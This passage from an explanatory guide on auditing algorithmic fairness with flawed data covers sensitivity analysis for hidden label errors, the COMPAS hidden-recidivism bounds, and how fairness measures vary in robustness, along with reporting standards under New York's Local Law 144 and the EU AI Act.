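The shared correction made a wrong result far worse, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each side of a comparison, with intervals, and weakening the claim if the rates differ or the judge is poor. Similar error rates do not guarantee a good result, however. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's measured quality did not differ significantly between them, yet the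 shared correction reported a difference of 8.9 points.

Corrected comparisons can be reliable when each group has its own human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated judges that favour one group and found that tests based on prediction-powered inference kept false alarms at the intended rate. When some groups have few human labels, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines the corrected estimates with information from related categories. The combined estimates were more accurate than separate ones, but they share the drawback of pooling described earlier.

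A handful of human labels may not be enough to correct a judge's errors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)*, labelling 5% of the items, or five to seven of them, reduced a weak judge's error in the estimated share of positives from 28.6 points to 3.0. But the researchers used the true labels to choose a balanced mix of positives and negatives. An auditor cannot do that, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple random sample would help less.

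## Testing how much hidden error would overturn the result

Re-labelling arrest records cannot reveal offences that the police never discovered. But an auditor using a proxy outcome such as rearrest can still calculate how far the proxy would have to differ from the real outcome to change the audit's conclusion.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a proxy for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because unequal access to care keeps spending on Black patients low. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that used costs as the outcome label would have missed this,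 because the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in hiring, where a company trains a model to predict performance reviews and also uses reviews to check the model's fairness. If managers underrate one group, a model that reproduces their ratings can pass the fairness check.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) gives an example of how policing distorts arrest data, in which someone in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be rearrested than an equally law-abiding person elsewhere. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) combined real rearrest records with simulated reoffending and found that even the choice of inputs for a risk score depends on the assumed relationship between rearrest and reoffending.

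A proxy can still be informative in some cases. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) studies a calibration test that checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If equally ill people cost the same whatever their race, a score that fails the test on costs will also fail on illness. A pass is weaker evidence, because costs may be too loosely related to illness to reveal a difference. If equally ill people cost different amounts depending on their race, a score that passes on costs will usually fail on illness.

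Sometimes the auditor can choose between several proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a tool that compares candidate outcomes, here total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. It needed records of only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Such a tool can only pick the best of the recorded outcomes, all of which may be distorted.

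### The smallest error that changes the conclusion

A sensitivity analysis shows how a result changes as the assumed amount of data error grows. Its most useful figure is often the tipping point, the smallest amount of error that would change the conclusion.

Suppose the second version of the benefit example now describes what the agency's records show, and nobody can check who was really eligible. The records list 400 members of N as eligible, and the algorithm approved 280 of them, or 70%, against 80% in M. Some of the 400 may not be eligible. If the algorithm refused all of those wrongly listed people, the gap closes when

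280 / (400 − x) = 80%, so x = 50

If the errors are unrelated to the decision, the algorithm will have approved a fifth of the wrongly listed people, as it did with other ineligible members of N. The gap then closes when

(280 − 0.2x) / (400 − x) = 80%, so x ≈ 67

Other kinds of error have other tipping points.

| Hidden error | Number needed to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Ineligible people in N listed as eligible, all refused | 50, or 12.5% of N's eligible list |
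| Ineligible people in N listed as eligible, a fifth of them approved | 67, or 17% of N's eligible list |
| Eligible people in N listed as ineligible, all approved | Impossible: all 120 such records would raise N's rate only to 76.9% |
| Eligible people in M listed as ineligible, all refused | 514, or 9.5% of M's ineligible list |

The auditor then has to judge whether errors of this size are plausible. If similar records elsewhere are wrong about 2% of the time, the gap is probably real, but if they are wrong 15% of the time, it may not be. Fewer errors would make the gap statistically insignificant. If the 10,000 applicants represent a larger population, 29 refused people in N wrongly listed as eligible would be enough.

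When a measure is hard to rearrange algebraically, an auditor can estimate how many errors would overturn the result. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines how numerical differences between computers change a model's decisions, divides the audit's distance from its pass mark by the largest change that one decision can cause. This gives an estimate of how many changed decisions would bring the audit to the pass mark. The same method works for label errors. Removing one refused person from N's eligible list raises N's rate by 0.175 points, so closing a 10-point gap should take about 57 removals. The exact answer is 50, because each removal has a slightly larger effect than the one before. The estimate also does not show that so many errors could really occur.

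### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Besides the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, it found a lower false negative rate. Among people with a new arrest, 28.0% of Black defendants had scored below 5, compared with 47.7% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

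Northpointe and other critics replied that unequal error rates do not show racial bias. In their view, a score is fair if it means the same thing for everyone, and COMPAS had similar positive predictive values for both groups and passed calibration tests.

Later research showed that a score generally cannot satisfy both sides when the groups have different rearrest rates. If π is the share of a group with a new arrest and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

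false positive rate = π / (1 − π) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × true positive rate

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% in each of two groups. Its false positive rate is 40% in the group where 50% of people have a new arrest, and 27% in the group where 40% do.

Some people therefore see the gap in error rates as a harmless by-product of different reoffending rates, and think it would disappear if those rates were equal. But the data record only rearrests, so white and Black defendants might reoffend equally often, with the police catching fewer of the white reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues calculated what the gaps in error rates would be in that case.

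### What equal reoffending would mean for COMPAS

They call people who reoffend without being arrested "hidden recidivists", and use α for the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. This share is the sum α = α₀ + α₁, where α₀ covers those with low scores and α₁ those with high scores, both as shares of all white defendants. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that there are no false arrests and the records for Black defendants are correct. α can also be read as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants.

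Let TP, FP, FN and TN be the recorded shares of white defendants in each cell of the confusion matrix, where a positive is a new arrest. Moving the hidden recidivists to the cells where they belong gives

false positive rate = (FP − α₁) / (FP + TN − α)

false negative rate = (FN + α₀) / (TP + FN + α)

positive predictive value = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP)

For a given α, each measure takes its highest and lowest values when the hidden recidivists all have high scores or all have low ones. In ProPublica's uncorrected file, which contains too many reoffenders, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so α = 0.12 makes the reoffending rates equal. The table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

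| Hidden recidivists with high scores | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, none | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| White, 23% | 23.5% | 54.5% | 67.2% |
| White, 52% | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| White, all | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |
| White, as recorded (α = 0) | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| Black, as recorded | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

If Black and white defendants reoffended at equal rates, both gaps in error rates would remain. The white false positive rate would be at most 29.2%, still far below the Black rate, and the white false negative rate would be at least 36.6%. For most values of α₁, the disparities would be larger than those ProPublica reported. The gap in false positive rates grows if more than 23% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, and the gap in false negative rates grows if less than 52% did. At least one gap therefore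 always grows, and both grow when the share is between 23% and 52%.

The positive predictive value, which Northpointe used to defend the score, is much less certain. Among white defendants with high scores, the true share of reoffenders could be anywhere from 59% to 94%.

The same hidden recidivists determine all three figures in a row, so an auditor cannot combine the highest false positive rate from one row with the lowest false negative rate from another. In their 2026 work on missing outcomes, Liu and colleagues likewise compare algorithms under the same assumed outcomes.

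### Which group has more hidden offending

These results depend on the assumption that police miss more white reoffenders. Surveys of drug use and drug arrests support this, but data on violent crime suggest the opposite. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. All involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of cases with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender.

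| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of the recorded simple-assault offenders were Black, and 26% of the assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The data exclude crimes that nobody reported to the police, so the rates probably overstate the share of all violent crimes that lead to an arrest.

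Reversing the assumption shrinks the COMPAS gap. If 12% of Black defendants were hidden recidivists who had high scores as often as the known ones, and the white records were correct, the Black false positive rate would be 35.9%, and the gap in false positive rates would fall from 21 points to about 12. Fogliato and colleagues also show that when both groups have hidden recidivists, even which group has the higher false negative rate depends on assumptions about each group. Unless there is good evidence about which group has more errors, an auditor should run the analysis in both directions.

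### A calibration pass and a calibration failure

Hidden reoffending can also change the result of a calibration test. COMPAS passed a test that compared rearrest rates between Black and white defendants at each score. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would fail if 20 white defendants, less than 1% of the total, were hidden recidivists and all had a score of 8, where the recorded rates already differed most. When they capped hidden recidivists at a tenth of the known ones at each score, COMPAS would fail with 30, who had scores of 6, 7 and 8.

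Those figures assume the most damaging pattern of errors. Another test was for a single overall difference between the groups after accounting for the score. COMPAS could fail this test if 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, and would fail it at 7% whatever scores the hidden recidivists had. In both cases the score would underestimate the risk of white defendants. But a fairly small difference can be enough to fail a significance test, so these numbers do not show that COMPAS is badly calibrated.

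The researchers also analysed data from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing on people sentenced in the state's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006. The Commission had reported that its own risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers had no access to that tool, so they trained their own score on the same data and tested it on 55,031 other offenders. Their score also overestimated the risk of white offenders, who were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score.

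In this case, hidden reoffending could turn a failure into a pass. The test by score level included 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 of whom had been rearrested. Another 1,001 hidden recidivists would be enough for the score to pass, so police would have to miss only 6.9% of white reoffenders. In the test for an overall difference, the score could pass if 3% to 13% of white offenders were hidden recidivists, depending on their scores. Above that range, it might underestimate their risk instead. If the Commission lowered white offenders' scores to fix the apparent fault, it could therefore make the scores less accurate.

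### Several kinds of error at once

Deriving formulas by hand becomes difficult when a dataset has several faults. Fawkes and colleagues use software to do the calculation for three kinds of fault: proxy outcomes, people missing from the data, and an organisation's own policies that affect the outcome. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, that group becomes more likely to default, and the defaults then appear to justify refusing its members loans.

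The method needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing what influences what. An arrow from group to recorded outcome, for example, allows error rates to differ between groups.
2. Replace the features that the auditor cannot see with a hidden cause that can affect both the outcome and the prediction.
3. Choose a sensitivity parameter, such as the largest share of outcome labels that could be wrong or the share of the population missing from the file.
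4. Add anything else that is known, such as that there were no false arrests.
5. Have the software search every probability distribution that fits the data and the assumptions for the smallest and largest possible gap.
6. Increase the parameter and repeat until the range is too wide to support the conclusion.

Because every variable has only a few possible values, step 5 is an optimisation problem that a computer can handle. If the search stops early, the range is still valid but may be wider than necessary. On the COMPAS data, the software reproduced the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand.

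Partial identification means calculating a range of values consistent with the data. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, apply it to whether a person would have received a different decision as a member of another group. This is uncertain even with perfect records, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. The paper demonstrates the method on COMPAS scores by race, age and sex.

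Fawkes and colleagues also examined how common these problems are in standard fairness datasets. They report proxy outcomes in 69% and selection problems in 85% of what they describe as 14 datasets, but their detailed list has only 12 with a real decision task. Of those 12, 9 have a proxy outcome, 11 have a selection problem and 8 have all three faults. These counts record the researchers' judgements about whether a problem exists and don't measure its size. For example, they count hospital readmission as a proxy for continuing illness but consider it a fairly reasonable one.

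One test used a model trained on the Adult census data to satisfy equalized odds, and allowed up to 5% of the outcome labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the gap reached its maximum possible value, so the data could no longer rule out even the most extreme disparity.

### Narrowing the range one assumption at a time

A range that includes every possible gap doesn't help decide whether to keep an algorithm. Worst-case bounds become this wide partly because they allow all the errors to fall in the same small group. High-earning women make up less than 4% of the Adult data, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect every one of them.

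Adding assumptions one at a time can narrow the range and also shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. Suppose up to 5% of the labels in the benefit example are wrong. Each row of the table adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | N's true positive rate compared with M's |
|---|---|
| At most 500 of the 10,000 labels are wrong | 85 points lower to 28 points higher |
| At most 5% are wrong in each group | 29 points lower to 9 points higher |
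| No eligible person is listed as ineligible | 26 points lower to 3 points higher |
| Among ineligible people, errors are unrelated to the decision | 19 points lower to 3 points lower |

Only the last assumption establishes that N is worse off. The auditor should therefore find out whether the officials who recorded eligibility could have deferred to the algorithm's decisions, because such deference would make the assumption false. Rambachan and colleagues similarly recommend basing such restrictions on knowledge of the field or on features of the study design.

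An auditor who made all four assumptions at the start would report a gap of 3 to 19 points and might never notice that this range depended on the last assumption. Fawkes and colleagues show the same problem in the COMPAS data. If one assumes that the police are equally likely to miss reoffenders with high and low scores, the white false negative rate is exactly 47.7%, no matter how many hidden recidivists there are. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 36.6% to 59.9% when α is 0.12.

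The assumption is doubtful, because a long criminal record can raise a person's score and may also attract more police attention. But the opposite extreme, in which every hidden recidivist has a low score, is also unlikely. Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden recidivists to have a wide variety of scores, which would make their worst-case bounds too conservative.

Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, because stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. The economist Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. An auditor who publishes the results under each set of assumptions, from weakest to strongest, lets readers decide which assumptions to accept.

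### Which fairness measures withstand error best

The same errors affect some measures more than others. The table shows the possible values of N's rates in the benefit example if up to 50 of its 1,000 outcome labels are wrong.

| Measure for N | As recorded | Possible range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 20% | 12.7% to 26.2% | 13.5 points |
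| Share of refused people who are eligible | 20% | 11.7% to 28.3% | 16.7 points |
| True positive rate | 70% | 62.2% to 80% | 17.8 points |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 57.5% to 82.5% | 25 points |

The positive predictive value is especially sensitive to label errors here because it depends on the labels of only 400 approved people, so each error changes it by 0.25 percentage points. Wrong outcome labels don't affect the selection rate, but missing people can. If 50 members of N were missing from the file, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 38.1% to 42.9%.

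Fawkes and colleagues found a similar pattern across their datasets. Gaps in selection rates were the least fragile, followed by gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Equalized odds was more fragile because it uses the larger of those two gaps, and gaps in predictive values were generally the most fragile. But the order varied. In the German credit, law school and student data, for example, gaps in false negative rates tended to be more fragile than gaps in positive predictive value.

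They had trained these models to satisfy fairness criteria, so the bounds show how large a gap might remain in a model that appears fair. This matters for real audits because organisations can also adjust a model until it passes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that tuning an algorithm to reduce the gap among accepted people can hide the true gap.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) found that different fairness criteria withstand different kinds of error in the training data. In one case, earlier decision-makers had labelled some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. Models trained on these labels and constrained to have equal selection rates or equal true positive rates still had them when judged by the correct labels, but models constrained to have equal false positive rates did not.

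Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that such results could help people choose between fairness criteria. That is reasonable when two measures address the same concern, but a robust measure can be irrelevant to the auditor's question. An auditor who wants to know whether eligible people go without the benefit needs the true positive rate, even though its range is wider.

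## Reporting the result and judging an audit report

Readers of an audit usually see only the published report, so the auditor has to include enough about the data for them to judge whether a gap is real.

### Stating what the audit claims

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem for robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The paper distinguishes tests, which produce observations, from audits, which judge whether the evidence is enough to support a specific claim. A robustness claim names the system, the expected behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark. The researchers drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications, and 128 practitioners rated them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led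 to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers. The ratings show that practitioners consider the requirements relevant, but nobody has yet tested whether using them improves real audits.

A fairness audit needs an equally specific claim, because "the algorithm is fair" is too vague to check. The benefit agency could claim that, among eligible people whose applications it decided last year, the algorithm approved members of M and N at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. This claim specifies the population, the measure and the tolerance, and makes clear that the result depends on knowing who was really eligible.

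### A weak results table and an adequate one

Take the second version of the benefit example, in which the algorithm approves 80% of eligible people in M and 70% in N. A weak report might contain only this table:

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 44% | 1.00 | Pass |
| N | 40% | 0.91 | Pass |

The figures are correct, but the table leaves out error rates, the number of people and who is missing.

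An adequate report on the same decisions requires more checking. Suppose the agency knows the true eligibility of everyone it approved. The auditor has investigators check 280 randomly chosen refusals in each group and all 58 refusals of people whose group is unknown. A second investigator then re-checks each of these refusals without seeing the first result.

| | M | N | Group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
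| Applications received last year | 9,270 | 1,060 | 103 |
| Withdrawn before a decision and excluded | 270 | 60 | 3 |
| Decided | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Approved | 3,960 | 400 | 42 |
| Approved and eligible | 2,880 | 280 | 30 |
| Refusals investigated | 280 of 5,040 | 280 of 600 | 58 of 58 |
| Found eligible among those | 40 | 56 | 10 |
| Findings changed by the second check | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated true positive rate | 80% | 70% | 75% |
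| 95% interval | 75.5% to 84.5% | 66.4% to 73.6% | Everyone checked |

Below the table, the auditor should report three more results:

- The gap between M and N is 10 points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 15.7.
- Depending on which groups the 100 unknown people belong to, the estimate could be anywhere from 7.7 to 11.9 points.
- The interval would include zero if about 11 of the 56 refused members of N whom investigators found eligible were really ineligible. The gap would disappear if about 23 were.

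A reader can compare those 11 errors with the four findings that the second check changed in N. The gap looks real unless both investigators made the same mistakes. The table also shows that members of N withdrew about twice as often as members of M, and the auditor should find out why. If staff expected some of them to be refused and therefore advised them to withdraw, the audit has left out people whom the process turned away.

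### Comparing a result with an ordinary rerun

Some results change every time an auditor repeats the analysis. Tomar argues that a report should therefore include a rerun baseline, which is how often the result changes when all the group labels are present and only chance differs.

The study simulated audits that compare five ways of building a model and recommend one. The data came from a US census survey, and the four tasks were to predict whether people had a high income, had a job, had public health insurance or had moved house. Tomar divided the data for each task into training and test sets in 28 ways, by year or by state, and ran each split with five seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. This gave 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 combinations, or clusters.

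Of the five candidates, one was a model with no fairness correction, two created new training records by mixing existing ones, and one gave some records more weight. The fifth, threshold optimisation, set a separate cutoff for each group to satisfy equalized odds. Tomar chose the recommended method in four ways, such as taking the one with the smallest gap among those that lost no more than one point of accuracy.

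Tomar then hid group labels from the candidate methods in ten ways. Seven hid them at random, keeping between 0% and 80% of them. In the other three, people in the largest combination of race and sex were four times as likely as others to keep their labels. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons with the complete-label audit. But rerunning the complete-label audit with a different seed changed the recommendation in 53.8% of cases, so the 37.3% alone is not strong evidence that missing labels make audits unreliable.

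Recommendations changed more often than this baseline only when Tomar hid all the labels, which changed them in 60.2% of cases. Without labels, two of the correction methods produced the same model as no correction, and the program chose between them alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

These results do not show that missing labels matter less than chance. The reruns also changed which records the program sampled, while the hidden-label runs kept the same records, and Tomar acknowledges that a baseline with fixed records would be lower. More importantly, Tomar always used complete group labels to evaluate the models and choose between them, so the experiment measured how missing labels change a recommendation, not how they distort a measured gap. Most auditors with missing labels have both problems. The 53.8% is still a useful warning, because a recommendation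 that changes in more than half of reruns is a poor basis for choosing a model.

#### Subgroup results after calibration

Tomar also looked for fairness improvements that hid harm to a subgroup. An improvement counted if the method narrowed the gap by race or by sex by at least one point, but either widened a gap between combinations of race and sex by at least one point or reduced accuracy for the worst-off combination by at least half a point. This was true of 69.9% of 31,154 improvements, compared with a baseline of 55.0% from pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their seeds.

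| Result | First figure | Rerun baseline | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation harmed a subgroup while narrowing a gap | 94.2% | 55.0% | 61.7% among models accurate enough to recommend |
| The worst-off subgroup changed after threshold optimisation | 73.4% | 58.4% | A 15-point excess remains |

The first calibrated figure comes from only 256 cases, and its interval runs from 53.5% to 70.1%, so it may be no higher than the baseline. The other 98% of threshold optimisation's improvements came from models that had lost too much accuracy for the auditor to recommend them.

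Threshold optimisation reduced accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off subgroup. Tomar concludes that it narrowed gaps mostly by making the model worse for everyone, which is known as levelling down. A report that gives only the gap would make this look like an improvement.

#### The nine-field disclosure standard

Tomar turns these findings into nine items that an audit report should contain:

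| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method the auditor could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | How the auditor chose, including the accuracy limit and tie-breaker |
| 3. Identical candidates | Methods that made the same predictions with the available labels |
| 4. Rerun baseline | How often the result changes across seeds with all labels present |
| 5. Label availability | The share of group labels present and the number unknown |
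| 6. Missingness | Whether labels are missing at random, and which groups lack them |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combined groups, beside those for single attributes |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any group, beside overall accuracy |
| 9. Worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often that changes across seeds |

The standard adds little work because auditors already have most of this information and need only one rerun for the baseline. Fields 1 to 3 matter mainly when an auditor recommends a method, and less when the audit measures a finished system. The list omits several items that the benefit agency's report needed, including the source and error rate of outcome labels, confidence intervals, and the error that would overturn the finding. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other readers.

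### New York's Local Law 144 as a reporting rule

New York City's hiring law requires a published audit to include the source and an explanation of the data, the number of candidates, the number in an unknown category, and the rates and impact ratios for each category (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require intervals. It also leaves the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

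#### Unknown and very small categories

The summary does not have to state how many of the people of unknown race or sex the tool selected. In the earlier example from New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, there were 250 such people, and the tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants recorded as Black. If all 250 were Black too and the white selection rate stayed the same, the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected, instead of the reported 0.84. If the summary also stated that the tool had selected 118 of the 250, the range would narrow to between 0.63 and 1.10, whatever their race.

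Even if an auditor leaves categories below 2% out of the impact ratios, the ratios can still include very small groups. In another example in the rules, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. That is 2.4%, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, a rate of 75%, which tied with Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had done so too and all other results had stayed the same, the impact ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75, below the common 0.8 threshold. Readers of impact ratios should therefore check how many people are in the group with the highest rate.

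#### What researchers found in published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, most applicants lacked this information.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Under worst-case bounds for the missing labels, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Those bounds assume that everyone with a missing label belongs to the same group, which is unlikely. Assuming that these people are distributed across groups like everyone else reduced the figure to 28%. The audits therefore often could not establish whether a tool met the threshold, but the 70% does not mean that most ratios were below it.

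The source of the data was often a problem too. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data from real use, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, and some test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither kind of data can show how a tool treats real applicants. Even real data may not show what a particular employer does, because the rule measures how often each group scores above the median, while employers choose their own cutoffs. A group can score above the median as often as other groups but reach the top 10% much less often.

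Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool failed.

*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Null Compliance* (2024) found that the law was of limited value to job seekers because the reports were hard to find and use. As Gerchick and colleagues explain, employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the absence of a report does not prove a violation. For the same reason, the published audits may not represent hiring tools in general.

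#### Enforcement

The State Comptroller's December 2025 review covered enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

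According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that conducts these audits. DCWP promised stronger reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office, but declined to look for violations proactively or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCWP made these commitments at the time of the review, so they are not evidence that enforcement has since improved.

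### What EU law requires and permits

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The companies that develop these systems must also look for and address biases that could lead to discrimination. The law does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum group size. Companies document their compliance for authorities, so the public may never see the results.

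The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept these data standards but changed the rules on sensitive data. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. The amendments extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but do not require them to test for bias.

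Several conditions affect how an auditor can work:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The evidence that synthetic records can erase gaps helps to meet this condition.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data. On its face, this prevents an organisation from handing individual labels to an outside auditor under Article 4a, though it could calculate the counts itself.
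- The organisation has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It should therefore keep the counts for each group so that others can check the calculations later.
- The organisation has to secure the data, limit their reuse and record why it needed them.

The amendments are now in force, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, have been delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Organisations can already use sensitive data to prepare for tests that the law does not yet require.

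### When the data cannot support a conclusion

The right verdict is "inconclusive" when the plausible range for the gap includes both acceptable and unacceptable values. That range has to account for missing people and wrong labels as well as sampling error. The verdict also depends on the claim being tested. The benefit agency's interval of 4.3 to 15.7 points supports the claim that N is worse off than M, but does not show that the gap exceeds the 5-point tolerance.

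An auditor who reports an inconclusive result should explain which data would settle the question. In this example, the auditor could investigate another 280 refused members of M, the larger group. This would cut the margin from 5.7 points to about 4.7, which would put the whole interval above 5 points if the estimates stayed the same. Investigating more refusals in M helps because each one investigated so far represents 18 people, compared with about two in N. The auditor would also have to find out which group the 100 people with unknown membership belong to, because they could still bring the lower end below 5 points.

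Sometimes an auditor cannot get enough data, because a subgroup has only a handful of members or because nobody can observe the outcome for people who were refused. The auditor can still report what is known, such as selection rates or individual cases of harm, which is better than reporting a pass that the data do not support.

An organisation should not benefit from an inconclusive verdict if it chose not to collect the data or withheld them. A regulator can set a deadline for better data or restrict the system's use until the organisation provides them.

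### Questions to ask about an audit report

A reader can work through these questions in order. The early ones establish whether the report's figures describe the right people and decisions. If they don't, a narrow interval means little.

| Question | What a missing answer implies |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the report claim, about which people and period? | There is no specific finding to check, and the figures may describe someone else's applicants. |
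| 2. Do the decisions come from real use, a rerun of the model or test data? | The audit may have measured decisions that the system never made. |
| 3. Who chose the records, and how many people did each exclusion remove from each group? | The organisation may have selected favourable cases, or a filtering error may have created the gap. |
| 4. How many people in each group count towards each rate? | The reader cannot tell a gap from chance, especially in small groups. |
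| 5. How many people have no group label, and how did the system treat them? | The ranking of the groups could be wrong. If the number is known, the reader can at least calculate worst-case bounds. |
| 6. Where do the outcome labels come from, who lacks one, and how often are they wrong in each group? | Error rates are unreliable, though selection rates may still be usable. |
| 7. How wide are the intervals, and how many comparisons did the auditor make? | "No significant gap" may mean only that the audit was too small, and a single significant gap may be a false alarm. |
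| 8. Would a rerun give the same result? | A recommended method or a worst-off group may reflect chance. |
| 9. How much data error would overturn the finding, and is that much plausible? | The finding is provisional, even if its interval is narrow. |
| 10. What size of gap would be acceptable, and does the whole plausible range fall on one side of it? | "Pass" and "fail" are the auditor's opinion, and the result may be inconclusive. |
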